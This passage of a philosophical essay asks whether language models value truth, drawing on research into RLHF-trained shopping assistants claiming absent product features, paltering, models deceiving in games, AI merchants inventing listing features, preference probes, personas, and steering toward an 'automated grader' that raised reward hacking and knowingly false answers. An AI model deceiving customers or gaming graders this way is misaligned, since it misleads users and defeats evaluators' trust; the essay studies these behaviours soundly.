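The kind worker fits only the second half of step 4, about valuing something else more. He treats the statement's falsity as a reason not to make it, but he gives more weight to the widow's feelings.

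A consideration that is outweighed in one decision can still affect others. The kind worker would rather comfort the widow with something true, such as that her husband chose a phone people love, and would accept some awkwardness to do so. The bullshitter would have no preference between a comforting truth and a comforting lie. A researcher could test the shopping assistant similarly by letting it choose whether to lie to sell this phone or sell another honestly for slightly less profit. If customers would never discover the lie, the profit the assistant gave up to avoid lying would roughly measure how much weight it gave to truth.

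Frankfurt reports Saint Augustine's view that people who lie only as a means to another end lie unwillingly and are not liars in the strictest sense. This excludes the worker under duress and the kind worker, but it is too generous because it also excludes a salesman who lies for money every day. Almost nobody lies just for the sake of lying. The salesman lies in a much wider range of situations than the worker under duress.

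Stokke and Fallis discuss a way of telling which liars are also bullshitters. On this proposal, speakers are not guided by the truth if they would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not they believed it. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. She would still have said this to sell the umbrella if she had believed it. Jerry would rather watch television than go to Ben's house for dinner, so he tells Ben that he is having dinner with his mother. If he had really been having dinner with her, he would have said so because it was true.

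Stokke and Fallis offer this as one option among several. In earlier work, they argued that liars like Louise are not bullshitting, because Louise cares how the question about the weather is answered. She wants a particular answer, which she believes is false.

The proposal relies on a speaker's reasons, which are hard to observe when different reasons would produce the same words. A researcher can test the shopping assistant's reasons by reversing the incentive. Suppose a customer wants a phone without 5G, and the phone on offer has it. An assistant that says whatever will make the sale will say the phone lacks 5G, while one guided by the truth will say the phone has it. A superficialist would count this difference as part of what it is to have one reason rather than the other.

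A similar check applies to kindness, since someone might defend an assistant's false reassurances as white lies. A white lie depends on what the listener would feel. *TactfulToM* (2025), a set of tests about white lies in social situations, found that even the leading models at the time understood such lies less well than people did, especially the emotional reasons for them. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that gives every customer the same reassurance, including customers who will lose money because of it, is not showing much kindness.

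### Playing a liar or a bullshitter

Language models can take on some of these roles on request. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to role-play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter. When playing the liar, the models chose a wrong answer at least 96% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often identified the right answer and then ruled it out. A model doing this on instruction is much closer to the actor than to the liar, because the person who asked for the role knows not to believe the answers.

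The models were much worse at acting indifferent. Each question had four options, so a speaker who chose at random would be right about 25% of the time. In the bullshitter role, Gemma was right 11.9% of the time, Qwen 41.2% and GPT-OSS 76.1%. Morales and colleagues had expected this role to need the least reasoning, since a bullshitter doesn't need to track the truth, but all three models wrote more reasoning in it than they did as truth-tellers. Some of Qwen's reasoning was about what a bullshitter would do, which a speaker who was actually indifferent would not have to work out.

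### Misleading with the truth

A probe output of "true" would not show that the assistant values truth either. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) objects that Frankfurt's account misses bullshit that tracks the truth, such as an accurate graph drawn to mislead. If a customer asks about 5G and the assistant replies, "This phone works on every network in the country," the reply may be true, but the customer will probably take it as a yes even if the phone lacks 5G. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering, and a probe that tests each sentence for truth would not detect it.

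### Training an assistant to please customers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment very similar to the phone case. They used 1,200 scenarios from a simulated online marketplace. In each scenario, an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer can see only the prices. The assistant has a list of eight features for each product, such as 5G support, though some may be unspecified.

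The researchers made three versions of each scenario, for a total of 3,600. In these versions, the assistant's list gave the feature the customer wanted as either present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. The researchers chose that product because a customer would be happiest to hear that it had the feature, so an assistant that aims to please would have a motive to say it did.

The researchers tested two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards the replies people prefer. Here, the training rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what each reply claimed about the feature. The results below are for Llama 3 8B.

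| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The figures for Llama 2 7B rose similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent. The training achieved its aim, with more than 80% of replies now receiving the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%.

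Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the assistant's claims followed its information, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association between two sets of categories) to 1 (perfect association). The value fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They concluded that the assistant had mainly become less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than confused about the products.

When the feature was unspecified, the assistant had no basis for saying yes or no, so its confident claims were bullshit in Frankfurt's original sense. When the feature was absent, the same claim contradicted the list in front of it, as in the phone case. If the training had made the assistant completely indifferent to the truth, it would have claimed the feature equally often in both situations. It made the claim less often when the list ruled the feature out, and Cramér's V stayed above 0, so the truth still had some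 influence on its replies. But it still said yes in two-thirds of the cases where it had been told the answer was no, so it fails the first condition for valuing* truthfulness over a wide and important range of situations.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o3-mini look for four kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words, such as "many experts believe", by 26.8%. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant named the two models that had one. After RLHF, it recommended a cheaper vacuum whose filter type was unspecified, saying that it "may meet your requirement" and praising its price and bagless design.

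Paltering also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language reduced the value customers got from their decisions, and the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. These results are less secure than those about product features, because people disagreed about what belonged in each of the four categories. In a study with 1,200 participants, agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

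*The Polite Liar* (2025) claims more generally that RLHF builds indifference to truth into language models because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone rather than accuracy. This claim is too strong, because people often prefer accurate answers when they can check them, so the reward can favour truth indirectly. In the marketplace, the customer could see only the prices and so couldn't make that check. For a superficialist, a model's training history can only suggest which dispositions it has, so researchers still have to test for them.

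### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues also proposed a Bullshit Index (BI), which measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true, and y is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if the model claims that it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief p for the statements that the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the proportion of statements that the model claims are true. The correlation r is close to 1 if the model claims what it believes and close to −1 if it claims the opposite.

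If a model believes four statements to degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16. Their mean is 0.125, so σ is √0.125, or about 0.354. If the model is honest, it claims that the first two statements are true and the other two are false, so μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15 and q is 0.5. Then r = (0.7 / 0.354) × 0.5, or about 0.99, and BI is about 0.01. The table compares this with other ways of answering.

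| Statements claimed to be true | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | BI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.8 (honest) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 (fully reversed) | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| All four | 0.50 | none | undefined | undefined |

An honest speaker and one who reverses every claim get the same low index, as Frankfurt's distinction requires, because both respond to the truth. The sign of r distinguishes them. But the index is undefined for a speaker who says "true" every time, because μ₀ is calculated from the statements a speaker claims are false, and this speaker makes no such claims. A salesman who says yes to every question, whatever the facts, therefore gets no score, even though he is about as clear a case of indifference to the truth as there could be.

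The index also doesn't measure motive. A model that claimed the third statement was true would score 0.35 whether it did so to spare someone's feelings or for money.

After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). On a separate set of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which would indicate almost complete indifference, but the correlations printed beside these scores are ten times too large to produce them. The scores are also hard to interpret because of how the test was designed. The model's instructions always stated a drawback of the product, and the test recorded whether the model disclosed it. The index would be undefined for a model that disclosed every drawback. And if a model believed in all the drawbacks about equally firmly, its beliefs would vary too little for its claims to follow them.

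Liang and colleagues measured p, which they call the model's "internal belief", by questioning the model rather than by using a probe. They asked whether the product had the feature, offered the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the probability the model gave to each. This probability is a disposition to answer a question in a certain way, like the unpressured answers that researchers use to check truth probes. The index therefore compares two of the model's dispositions, what it would answer when asked for its belief and what it tells a customer. A superficialist can accept the whole study without counting anything beneath the surface as part of believing or valuing.

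### Later tests with incentives removed

Liang and colleagues trained two small models from 2023 and 2024, so their results show what this kind of training can do rather than how current assistants behave. The customer-service experiment described earlier used much newer models and found large differences between them. Researchers can learn more about why a model lies by changing what it stands to gain.

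Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, used simple games to test when models deceive without being told to. A model chose option A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice, and then the other player chose. In the main game, one player could win only at the other's expense, so a misleading message might help. In one comparison, every outcome was worth zero points. In a second, the other player had already chosen, so the message came too late to affect the result.

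All eighteen models sometimes misstated their choice. Eleven did so significantly more often in the competitive game than when there were no points to win, and eleven did so more often when the message could still affect the result. After correction for multiple comparisons, the effect of changing the points remained significant in only four models. Models that lie mainly when it benefits them resemble ordinary liars more than bullshitters or people who love deceiving. A reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced deception in eight models. It eliminated deception in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still deceived fairly often.

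These games also show a weakness of the Bullshit Index. The most deceptive models misstated their choice about half the time, which is the best policy for a player who expects a rational opponent, because the opponent then learns nothing from the messages. Such a player would score close to 1 on the index, even though it knows what it chose and has a strategic reason for making its messages unreliable.

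Penalizing lies is another way to test what a model cares about. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four models write product listings in competition with other AI merchants. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of them a leading model by then. Each merchant saw some of its product's real features, and the researchers checked any features it added against the full record. When told to win at all costs, merchants invented between 43% and 93% of their additions, depending on the model and which of six honesty instructions it received. Without an honesty instruction, the range was 82% to 99%.

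The researchers then let customers' complaints reduce a merchant's reputation and sales. This penalty alone barely changed the listings. Some merchants also received a short note each time their score fell, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. These merchants invented far fewer features, although the note did not mention honesty. If the note did not stay visible to them, they started inventing features again once their reputation recovered.

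Someone who is honest only from fear of the consequences behaves this way. Someone who values truth but yields to commercial pressure might also become more honest when the consequences of lying grew worse, but we would not expect them to relapse as soon as those consequences eased. For these merchants, the evidence therefore favours the first half of step 4, that they don't value truth, over the claim that they value it but value sales more.

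None of this evidence came from inside the models. A representationalist might reply that a truth probe is the wrong instrument, and that other internal states could distinguish the speakers. Huan and colleagues provide some support for this. They built steering vectors that separate white lies from malicious ones, and stating a falsehood from leaving out an important fact. With these vectors they could encourage or suppress each kind of lie, so the activations carry information about the kind of lie as well as the falsity of the statement. But they tested the vectors with instructions that called for each kind of lie. Just as the actor can play a liar without being one, a model can follow an instruction to tell a white lie without caring about anyone's feelings.

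## Internal representations of preference

A representationalist who thinks a truth probe is the wrong instrument would want one that detects what a model favours, not just what it represents as true. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) built something close to this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They recorded which tasks two language models chose, then looked for a direction in each model's activations that predicted its choices. They call this direction a preference vector.

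### From choices to a probe

The models were Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics, and harmful requests such as how to bribe officials. They showed a model two tasks at a time and had it choose one and complete it.

They then gave each task a number, called its utility, chosen so that differences between the numbers matched the model's choices as closely as possible. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, gives the formula:

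probability of choosing A over B = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the utilities of the two tasks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between them into a probability. If writing a story has a utility of 1.2 and filling in a table has a utility of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model should choose the story about 79% of the time. The probability depends only on this difference, so the utilities can show that a model prefers one task to another, but not that it likes either.

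Next, the researchers gave the model each task on its own and saved the activations from the end of the request, before the model replied. They fitted a linear probe to these activations. It has the same form as a truth probe, w·x + b, but it estimates the task's utility. The vector w is the preference vector. On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect.

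### Is it a preference or a description?

A probe could predict choices this well without detecting preference at all. If a model likes mathematics, a probe that recognises mathematics will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore distinguish descriptive representations, such as a representation of ice cream as cold, from evaluative ones, such as a representation of ice cream as good. They set three criteria for an evaluative representation:

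1. It predicts what the model prefers across different tasks and contexts.
2. Its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
3. Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

They left each of fourteen topics out of the fitting in turn and tested the probe on the left-out topic. The correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. They also fitted a probe to the output of a text encoder, a program that converts a text into numbers representing its content. This probe did worse than the probes on both models, and the gap was wider on left-out topics. So a task's content explains part of a model's preferences, but the model's activations contain more information about them.

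To test whether the probe follows changes in preference, they added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". On tasks about cheese, changes in the probe's output had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In a harder version, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. Out of 50 tasks, the probe's score rose most for the one that matched the new interest in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

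One test used an "evil" persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a reply that carried out each request, and applied the probe at the end of each reply. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the default assistant, but 1.15 higher when it played Kross. The text encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not change sign, so the wording of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal.

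The gap reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers applied the probe at the end of the reply. It shrank towards zero in Qwen, and in Gemma when they applied the probe at the end of the request. The cheese and biography tests are less dramatic but better evidence, because they worked in both models.

To test steering, the researchers added the preference vector to Gemma's activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% when they steered strongly against it to about 99% when they steered strongly towards it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. In a small trial on Qwen, steering barely changed the choices, although Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's. Therefore, only Gemma's vector meets all three criteria.

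### Scoring true statements higher

The researchers also applied each model's probe to 500 true and 500 false statements about facts that both models knew. They had fitted the probes to choices between tasks, without labelling anything as true or false, yet the probes separated the two groups. The groups' average scores differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs would be about 0.91 and 0.82.

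The preference vector bears more directly on whether a model values truth than a truth probe does. A truth probe can show that a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. The preference vector links that distinction to which tasks the model chooses and which it avoids, as we would expect if the model favoured saying true things.

But a probe on the text encoder separated true statements from false ones about as well, and the encoder doesn't choose anything. The vector might also represent something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues cite work by Yi-Long Lu and colleagues, who found a "valence-assent axis" in another Qwen model. Steering along that axis changed the model's judgements of value, sentiment and truth. A direction for general approval would give true statements high scores because they are correct, whether or not the model cared about honesty.

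The separation also depends on the character the model is playing. When the researchers told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar who found accuracy disgusting, false statements scored higher than true ones by about 1.84 standard deviations. A high score for true statements in one setting therefore may not carry over to another, though this result does not show that Gemma's default assistant places no value on truth.

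The statements also came with no incentive to lie. For the shopping assistant, a researcher could compare the probe's scores for "Yes, this phone has 5G" and "No, this phone does not have 5G" when a sale depends on the answer and when it doesn't. If the false reply scored higher only when a sale depended on it, this would support the view that the assistant favours truth but favours the sale more. The researcher would still need to check how the assistant chose between honest and dishonest sales plans, because the probe has been tested mainly on choices between tasks.

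### Why both sides can welcome the vector

This method suits a superficialist because it starts from choices. Being disposed to choose one task over another is part of the dispositional profile of preferring it, and the researchers used such choices both to fit the probe and to check it, much as others check truth probes against a model's unpressured answers. A superficialist can still use the probe to estimate a model's preference for a new task without running many comparisons. But choosing a task is only part of the profile, and a model that chooses a task may not work harder at it.

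A representationalist can welcome the vector because it looks like part of a desire box. Chalmers said researchers usually lacked an independent record of a system's goals. Choices provide that record, and using them in Gemma revealed an internal state that varies with how much the model favours something, applies to subjects as different as cheese and crime, and influences what the model does.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams 2026) distinguishes scales that reflect preferences from scales that generate them, which helps explain why the two sides can agree on so much. Economists often describe people as if they were maximising a utility, and this kind of scale reflects preferences because it summarises people's choices without describing what goes on in their heads. A scale that generates preferences would be an internal quantity that a system uses to compare its options. The utilities that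 Gilg and colleagues fitted reflect preferences, and a superficialist needs nothing more. A representationalist hopes that the preference vector generates them, and Williams considers the steering result the strongest evidence so far for something like this in a language model.

Another experiment weakens the representationalist's case. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations and repeated the choices. About 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same, while removing random directions changed more of them. According to the researchers, the simplest interpretation is that many other directions also contribute to the choice. So the vector can influence Gemma's preferences but isn't needed for most of them, and a representationalist who identifies wanting with a particular internal state will have to look for a larger one.

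### Whose preferences are they?

The evil persona also raises the question of who has these preferences. Kross's utilities were slightly opposed to the default assistant's, with a correlation of −0.146, so a probe that could only predict what the assistant would like should do badly on Kross. But when the researchers applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activations while it played Kross, the probe's estimates correlated modestly with Kross's utilities, at +0.243. Across seven personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker, every persona's probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity between their preferences would suggest.

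The vector therefore seems to follow the preferences of whichever persona is active. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs that probes fitted to different personas all lean towards the assistant's preferences, and found no clear one. In 28 of 30 comparisons, a probe's estimates were closer to the preferences of the persona it was fitted to than to the assistant's, and what remained resembled the mathematician's preferences at least as much as the assistant's. A shared lean might be expected if a model also had preferences of its own beneath its personas, as some people suspect. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this the "shoggoth" view, after a shapeless alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask.

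This is some evidence against a hidden set of preferences, but the search covered only the preferences of the seven personas, so it could have missed a preference unlike any of theirs. The sharing between personas also has limits. When the researchers trained Qwen itself to be a sadist, instead of describing the character in a prompt, the default assistant's probe and the sadist's probe were each useless for predicting the other persona's preferences.

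If we attribute values to the model as a whole, a superficialist would find that Gemma matches few values closely, because it is disposed to favour kind tasks as the assistant and cruel ones as Kross. But ignoring the whole system would be a mistake. Marks and colleagues describe a "router" view, on which training could teach a model to switch between personas in whatever way keeps users engaged, even if no persona has that goal. Similarly, a shop's model might switch between a frank adviser and a flattering friend depending on which would sell more phones. A customer who asked only what each character valued would miss the system's disposition to pursue sales.

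Alternatively, the values may belong to the persona. Marks and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a story, whose goals and values we can sensibly discuss without attributing them to the author. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, go further, arguing that such characters plausibly have minds, with beliefs and desires of their own, though not necessarily consciousness. They rely on a version of interpretationism in which something has a mind if crediting it with beliefs and desires is the best way to predict its behaviour.

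They begin with a case in which this reasoning does not justify attributing a mind to a character. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, she as the Ruthless Queen and he as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's outbursts from her dislike of bards, but he can predict them just as well from Roberta's wish to play the Queen convincingly. That wish also explains what happens when Roberta steps out of the role. Because the players' minds explain everything, there is no need to attribute a separate mind to the Queen.

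Keeling and Street argue that nobody is in Roberta's position when a language model writes a character's words. Different copies of a model, or even different models, may write different parts of one conversation, and the network has no unified psychology apart from its characters. They conclude that the character's beliefs and desires are the best available explanation of what it writes. They contrast such a character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways guessing what Wilson would do next would have no reason to agree, because the ball gives them no evidence, whereas two users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request can make the request and find out who was right.

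A third possibility is that nothing lasting has these values. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the persisting character is an illusion, because successive steps of a conversation may run in different data centres, connected only by the transcript. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation, not inside any one machine. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn.

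Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, dispute Birch's premise that the transcript is the only connection between a language model's processing steps. A model also keeps some of the information it computed about earlier words and uses it when writing later ones. They gave a Qwen model a conversation that had led it to call itself a "ghost in the machine", then edited this stored information for the model's own earlier replies, leaving the transcript unchanged. When they asked the model who it was, it gave that description all ten times before the edit and called itself a language model all ten times after.

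The case for persona-level minds still depends on there being no better candidate for a mind behind the persona. Williams notes that a few directions in a model's activations seem to switch whole personalities on and off. This is more like a person keeping in mind a part they have to play than like having a personality. Beckmann and Butlin think a model may make a persona real instead of pretending to be one, and they distinguish deep personas from shallow roles. In work they cite, a helpful assistant that was only playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, but a model drawn deeply into the character did not.

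A superficialist can use the same difference to decide whose values count. Suppose the shopping assistant is playing a dishonest role when a real customer needs help. If it drops the role, like the actor in the training video, its own values still guide its behavior. If it keeps lying, its dispositions have changed, and it matters little whether we say the assistant has changed or another character has replaced it.

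Duration also matters, because valuing is a standing attitude. Keeling and Street hold that a character exists only while a conversation produces it, and they doubt that a prompt with as little detail as "You are a pirate" creates a character with a mind. But a shop that asks whether its assistant values truth is asking about thousands of conversations. One of the views that Beckmann and Butlin take seriously suits this question better, because it treats the individual as a persona that the same model can produce repeatedly. On that view, the assistant could value truth as a person does, both before and after its conversation with any particular customer.

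### A desire, a feeling or a belief?

Even if the preference vector belongs to the assistant persona, it is unclear what kind of mental state the vector resembles. Williams examines recent claims that language models have internal states that function like pleasure and displeasure, and argues that the evidence also fits other interpretations. A high score for a task could mean that the assistant wants to do it, that the thought of doing it is pleasant in some functional sense, or that the assistant merely believes it is a good task.

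People can have one of these states without another. Some addicts badly want a drug but get little pleasure from it. A chess player can judge that a position is excellent without feeling anything. Someone can believe that the Icelandic sagas are valuable without valuing them.

Changing the vector changed what Gemma did, but the vector could still represent a belief rather than a desire. If Gemma is generally disposed to choose whatever it believes is good, changing that belief would change its choices too. Results from an earlier stage of training also leave the belief reading open. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on Gemma's base model, before any post-training, predicted the finished model's choices with a correlation of 0.63. A base model is unlikely to have desires. It may represent what the character it is writing would value, or complicated facts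 that happen to accompany value, such as "this action leads to food". Both kinds of representation are closer to beliefs than to desires.

One way to separate belief from desire would be to find tasks that the assistant calls more worthwhile but doesn't choose. It might say that checking a medical leaflet matters more than writing a limerick, yet keep choosing the limerick. The vector would look like a belief about what is good if its score were higher for the leaflet, and more like a desire if its score were higher for the limerick.

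Researchers could also test whether the vector responds to other people's preferences. Williams discusses a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for emotions in one of the company's models. The model used the same directions for its own apparent emotions, the user's, and those of characters in stories, so the directions may represent beliefs about who feels what. In a similar test of the preference vector, researchers could tell the model that the user's sister loves cheese. If tasks about cheese then scored higher, but the assistant was no more likely to choose them, the vector would be tracking what someone likes rather than what the assistant wants.

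Pleasure and displeasure need different tests. They have a neutral point between them, whereas the utilities behind the preference vector show only which of two tasks a model prefers. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin holds that a pleasant or unpleasant experience evaluates something that is happening or imagined, and tentatively adds that it feeds into further thought. Motivation to do something is different because it comes at the end of that process. In Gemma, steering worked best in layers before those that seemed to store the final choice. This suggests that the vector contributes to the decision instead of recording its outcome, which leaves open the possibility that it represents pleasure or displeasure.

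Williams proposes the painkiller test, which could be a more direct check. People in pain often act to change the feeling itself, such as by taking a pill that does nothing for the injury. A researcher could give a model three buttons without explaining what they do. One would push its activations along the suspected pleasure direction, another would push them the opposite way, and the third would do nothing. If the state works like pleasure, the model should learn to prefer the button that increases it, especially when the state starts at a low level. A model that only wanted to do certain tasks would have no such reason to press that button.

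Another of Williams's tests uses the fact that people in a bad mood tend to interpret ambiguous events pessimistically. Researchers could steer a model along the same direction and see whether its interpretations became more pessimistic. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because the model might be playing a character in a bad mood, and its training data contains many descriptions of how such people think.

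## What steering shows about a disposition

Steering changes the system that researchers are studying. Suppose a researcher adds a lying vector to the shopping assistant's activations, and the assistant starts telling customers that phones without 5G have it. The assistant may have been ready to lie all along, or the researcher may have turned an honest assistant into a dishonest one. People face the same puzzle when a polite colleague becomes insulting after several drinks. Some think he showed what he really felt about them, and others say he wasn't himself.

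For a superficialist, what the assistant values depends on the dispositions it has when nobody is steering it. Philosophers have described several ways a test for a disposition can mislead.

### Finks, masks and mimics

On the simplest account of dispositions, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to this account.

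In 1994, C. B. Martin described a dead wire attached to a machine called an electro-fink. The machine detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The wire is dead until someone tests it, yet it would conduct electricity if tested. On a reverse setting, the machine makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. A fink is anything that adds or removes a disposition just when a test begins. A teacher who asks a daydreaming pupil "Are you listening?" acts as a fink, because the question makes the pupil listen. According to *Minkish dispositions*, David Lewis thought that Martin had decisively refuted the simple account.

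Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) discussed a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass would survive a knock, but it is still fragile. The packing is a mask, because it keeps the glass from breaking without changing the glass itself.

A mimic produces a disposition's usual result without the disposition. In an example from Lewis (1997), a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. A. D. Smith had discussed this kind of case in 1977. A more familiar example is a child who says thank you for every present only because her father nudges her each time.

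Lewis revised the simple account to handle finks. On his version, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would, together with the test, cause the typical result, provided the object kept it long enough. This property is the basis of the disposition. A live wire on the reverse setting still counts as live because of its free electrons, even though the machine would interfere with them during a test.

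The weights are the obvious candidate for the basis of a language model's disposition, and steering doesn't change them. But adding the same vector at one layer for every token has exactly the same effect as building a constant into that layer, so a model under constant steering behaves just like a different model without steering. The comparison is weaker if the researcher steers only some tokens or stops steering before the model makes its choice.

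### Three readings of a steering result

If steering makes the assistant lie, the steering may have supplied a condition the assistant could meet in ordinary use. For example, the vector might have the same effect as a line about sales targets in the shop's instructions. In that case, the lies reveal a disposition the assistant already had.

Steering may instead have removed a mask. Suppose the assistant tells the truth only because it is told in its instructions that a manager reads every conversation, and the vector makes it ignore those instructions. Then the assistant was already disposed to lie when unsupervised, and the supervision stopped this from showing.

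Or steering may have altered the basis of the disposition, as the electro-fink does to the dead wire. In that case the steered assistant is disposed to lie, but we learn little from this about the unsteered one.

| Reading | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Steering supplied an ordinary condition | An ordinary prompt changes the same behaviour in the same way, and a small push is enough |
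| Steering removed a mask | The same behaviour appears when the suspected mask is missing for ordinary reasons |
| Steering altered the basis | No ordinary prompt has the same effect, only large pushes work, and much else about the model changes too |

Researchers often compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same size. If the random vectors also make the assistant lie, the researcher has probably just disrupted the assistant. If they don't, the steering vector's direction matters, but the vector could still have altered the basis of the disposition.

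A vector can also act as a mimic. If it only made the word "yes" more likely, the assistant would falsely say that the phone has 5G without being any more disposed to deceive. To check for this, the researcher could ask whether the phone lacks 5G, since "yes" would then be true.

Small pushes are better evidence than large ones because they keep the activations closer to values the model reaches without steering, but they may not always be available. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that the range of usable strengths was narrower in larger models. Its author also suspects that steering against a clearly known fact does more harm than steering against a vague inference, such as whether the model is being tested. The phone's lack of 5G is a clearly known fact for an assistant with the product sheet.

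The mask reading has a further difficulty when the supposed mask is inside the model. Handfield holds in *Unfinkable dispositions* that nothing intrinsic to an object can be a fink or a mask for its own dispositions. This is plausible for conscience. If a woman's conscience always stops her from stealing, it is part of her honesty rather than a mask over her dishonesty. Similarly, if post-training gave the assistant an internal mechanism that reliably blocks lies, a researcher who switched it off would not uncover the assistant's real values.

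But other philosophers accept internal masks, and a superficialist must accept at least some. On the superficialist's account, the severely depressed mother still values her children because her illness is an excuse, and that illness is as internal as a conscience. One difference is that the illness interrupts an existing pattern that would return if it lifted, while a conscience that operates all her life is part of the pattern. By this standard, a lasting effect of post-training looks more like a conscience than an illness.

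### Steering towards an automated grader

In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026), researchers steered Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a person would evaluate it. The researchers added the vector at one layer, for every token.

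Pushing towards the automated grader lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It also increased the share of answers that were false even though the model had the correct information. In some cases, the model's written reasoning included the correct answer, followed by a remark that this looked like a trivia test, where the popular misconception often counts as right. The push also affected reward hacking (getting a high score in ways that defeat the purpose of the task). Pushing towards the human grader instead made the model more likely to give a better answer that would score lower.

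There is some evidence that the vector supplied an ordinary condition, one that any user could create by telling the model that a script will check its answer. When the researchers rephrased prompts to look more or less like automatically graded tasks, early results went in the same direction as steering.

A reader repeated the experiment and added a random vector for comparison. Each cell in the table shows the result of pushing in one direction, then in the opposite direction. For the grader vector, the first figure is for the human grader and the second is for the automated one.

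| Vector and strength | TruthfulQA score | Reward hacking (higher is worse) | Leaked company information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader, 0.1 | 0.870, 0.823 | 13, 23 | 72%, 88% |
| Random, 0.1 | 0.841, 0.851 | 18, 17 | 78%, 62% |
| Grader, 0.3 | 0.881, 0.796 | 5, 32 | 34%, 92% |
| Random, 0.3 | 0.853, 0.857 | 17, 14 | 94%, 48% |

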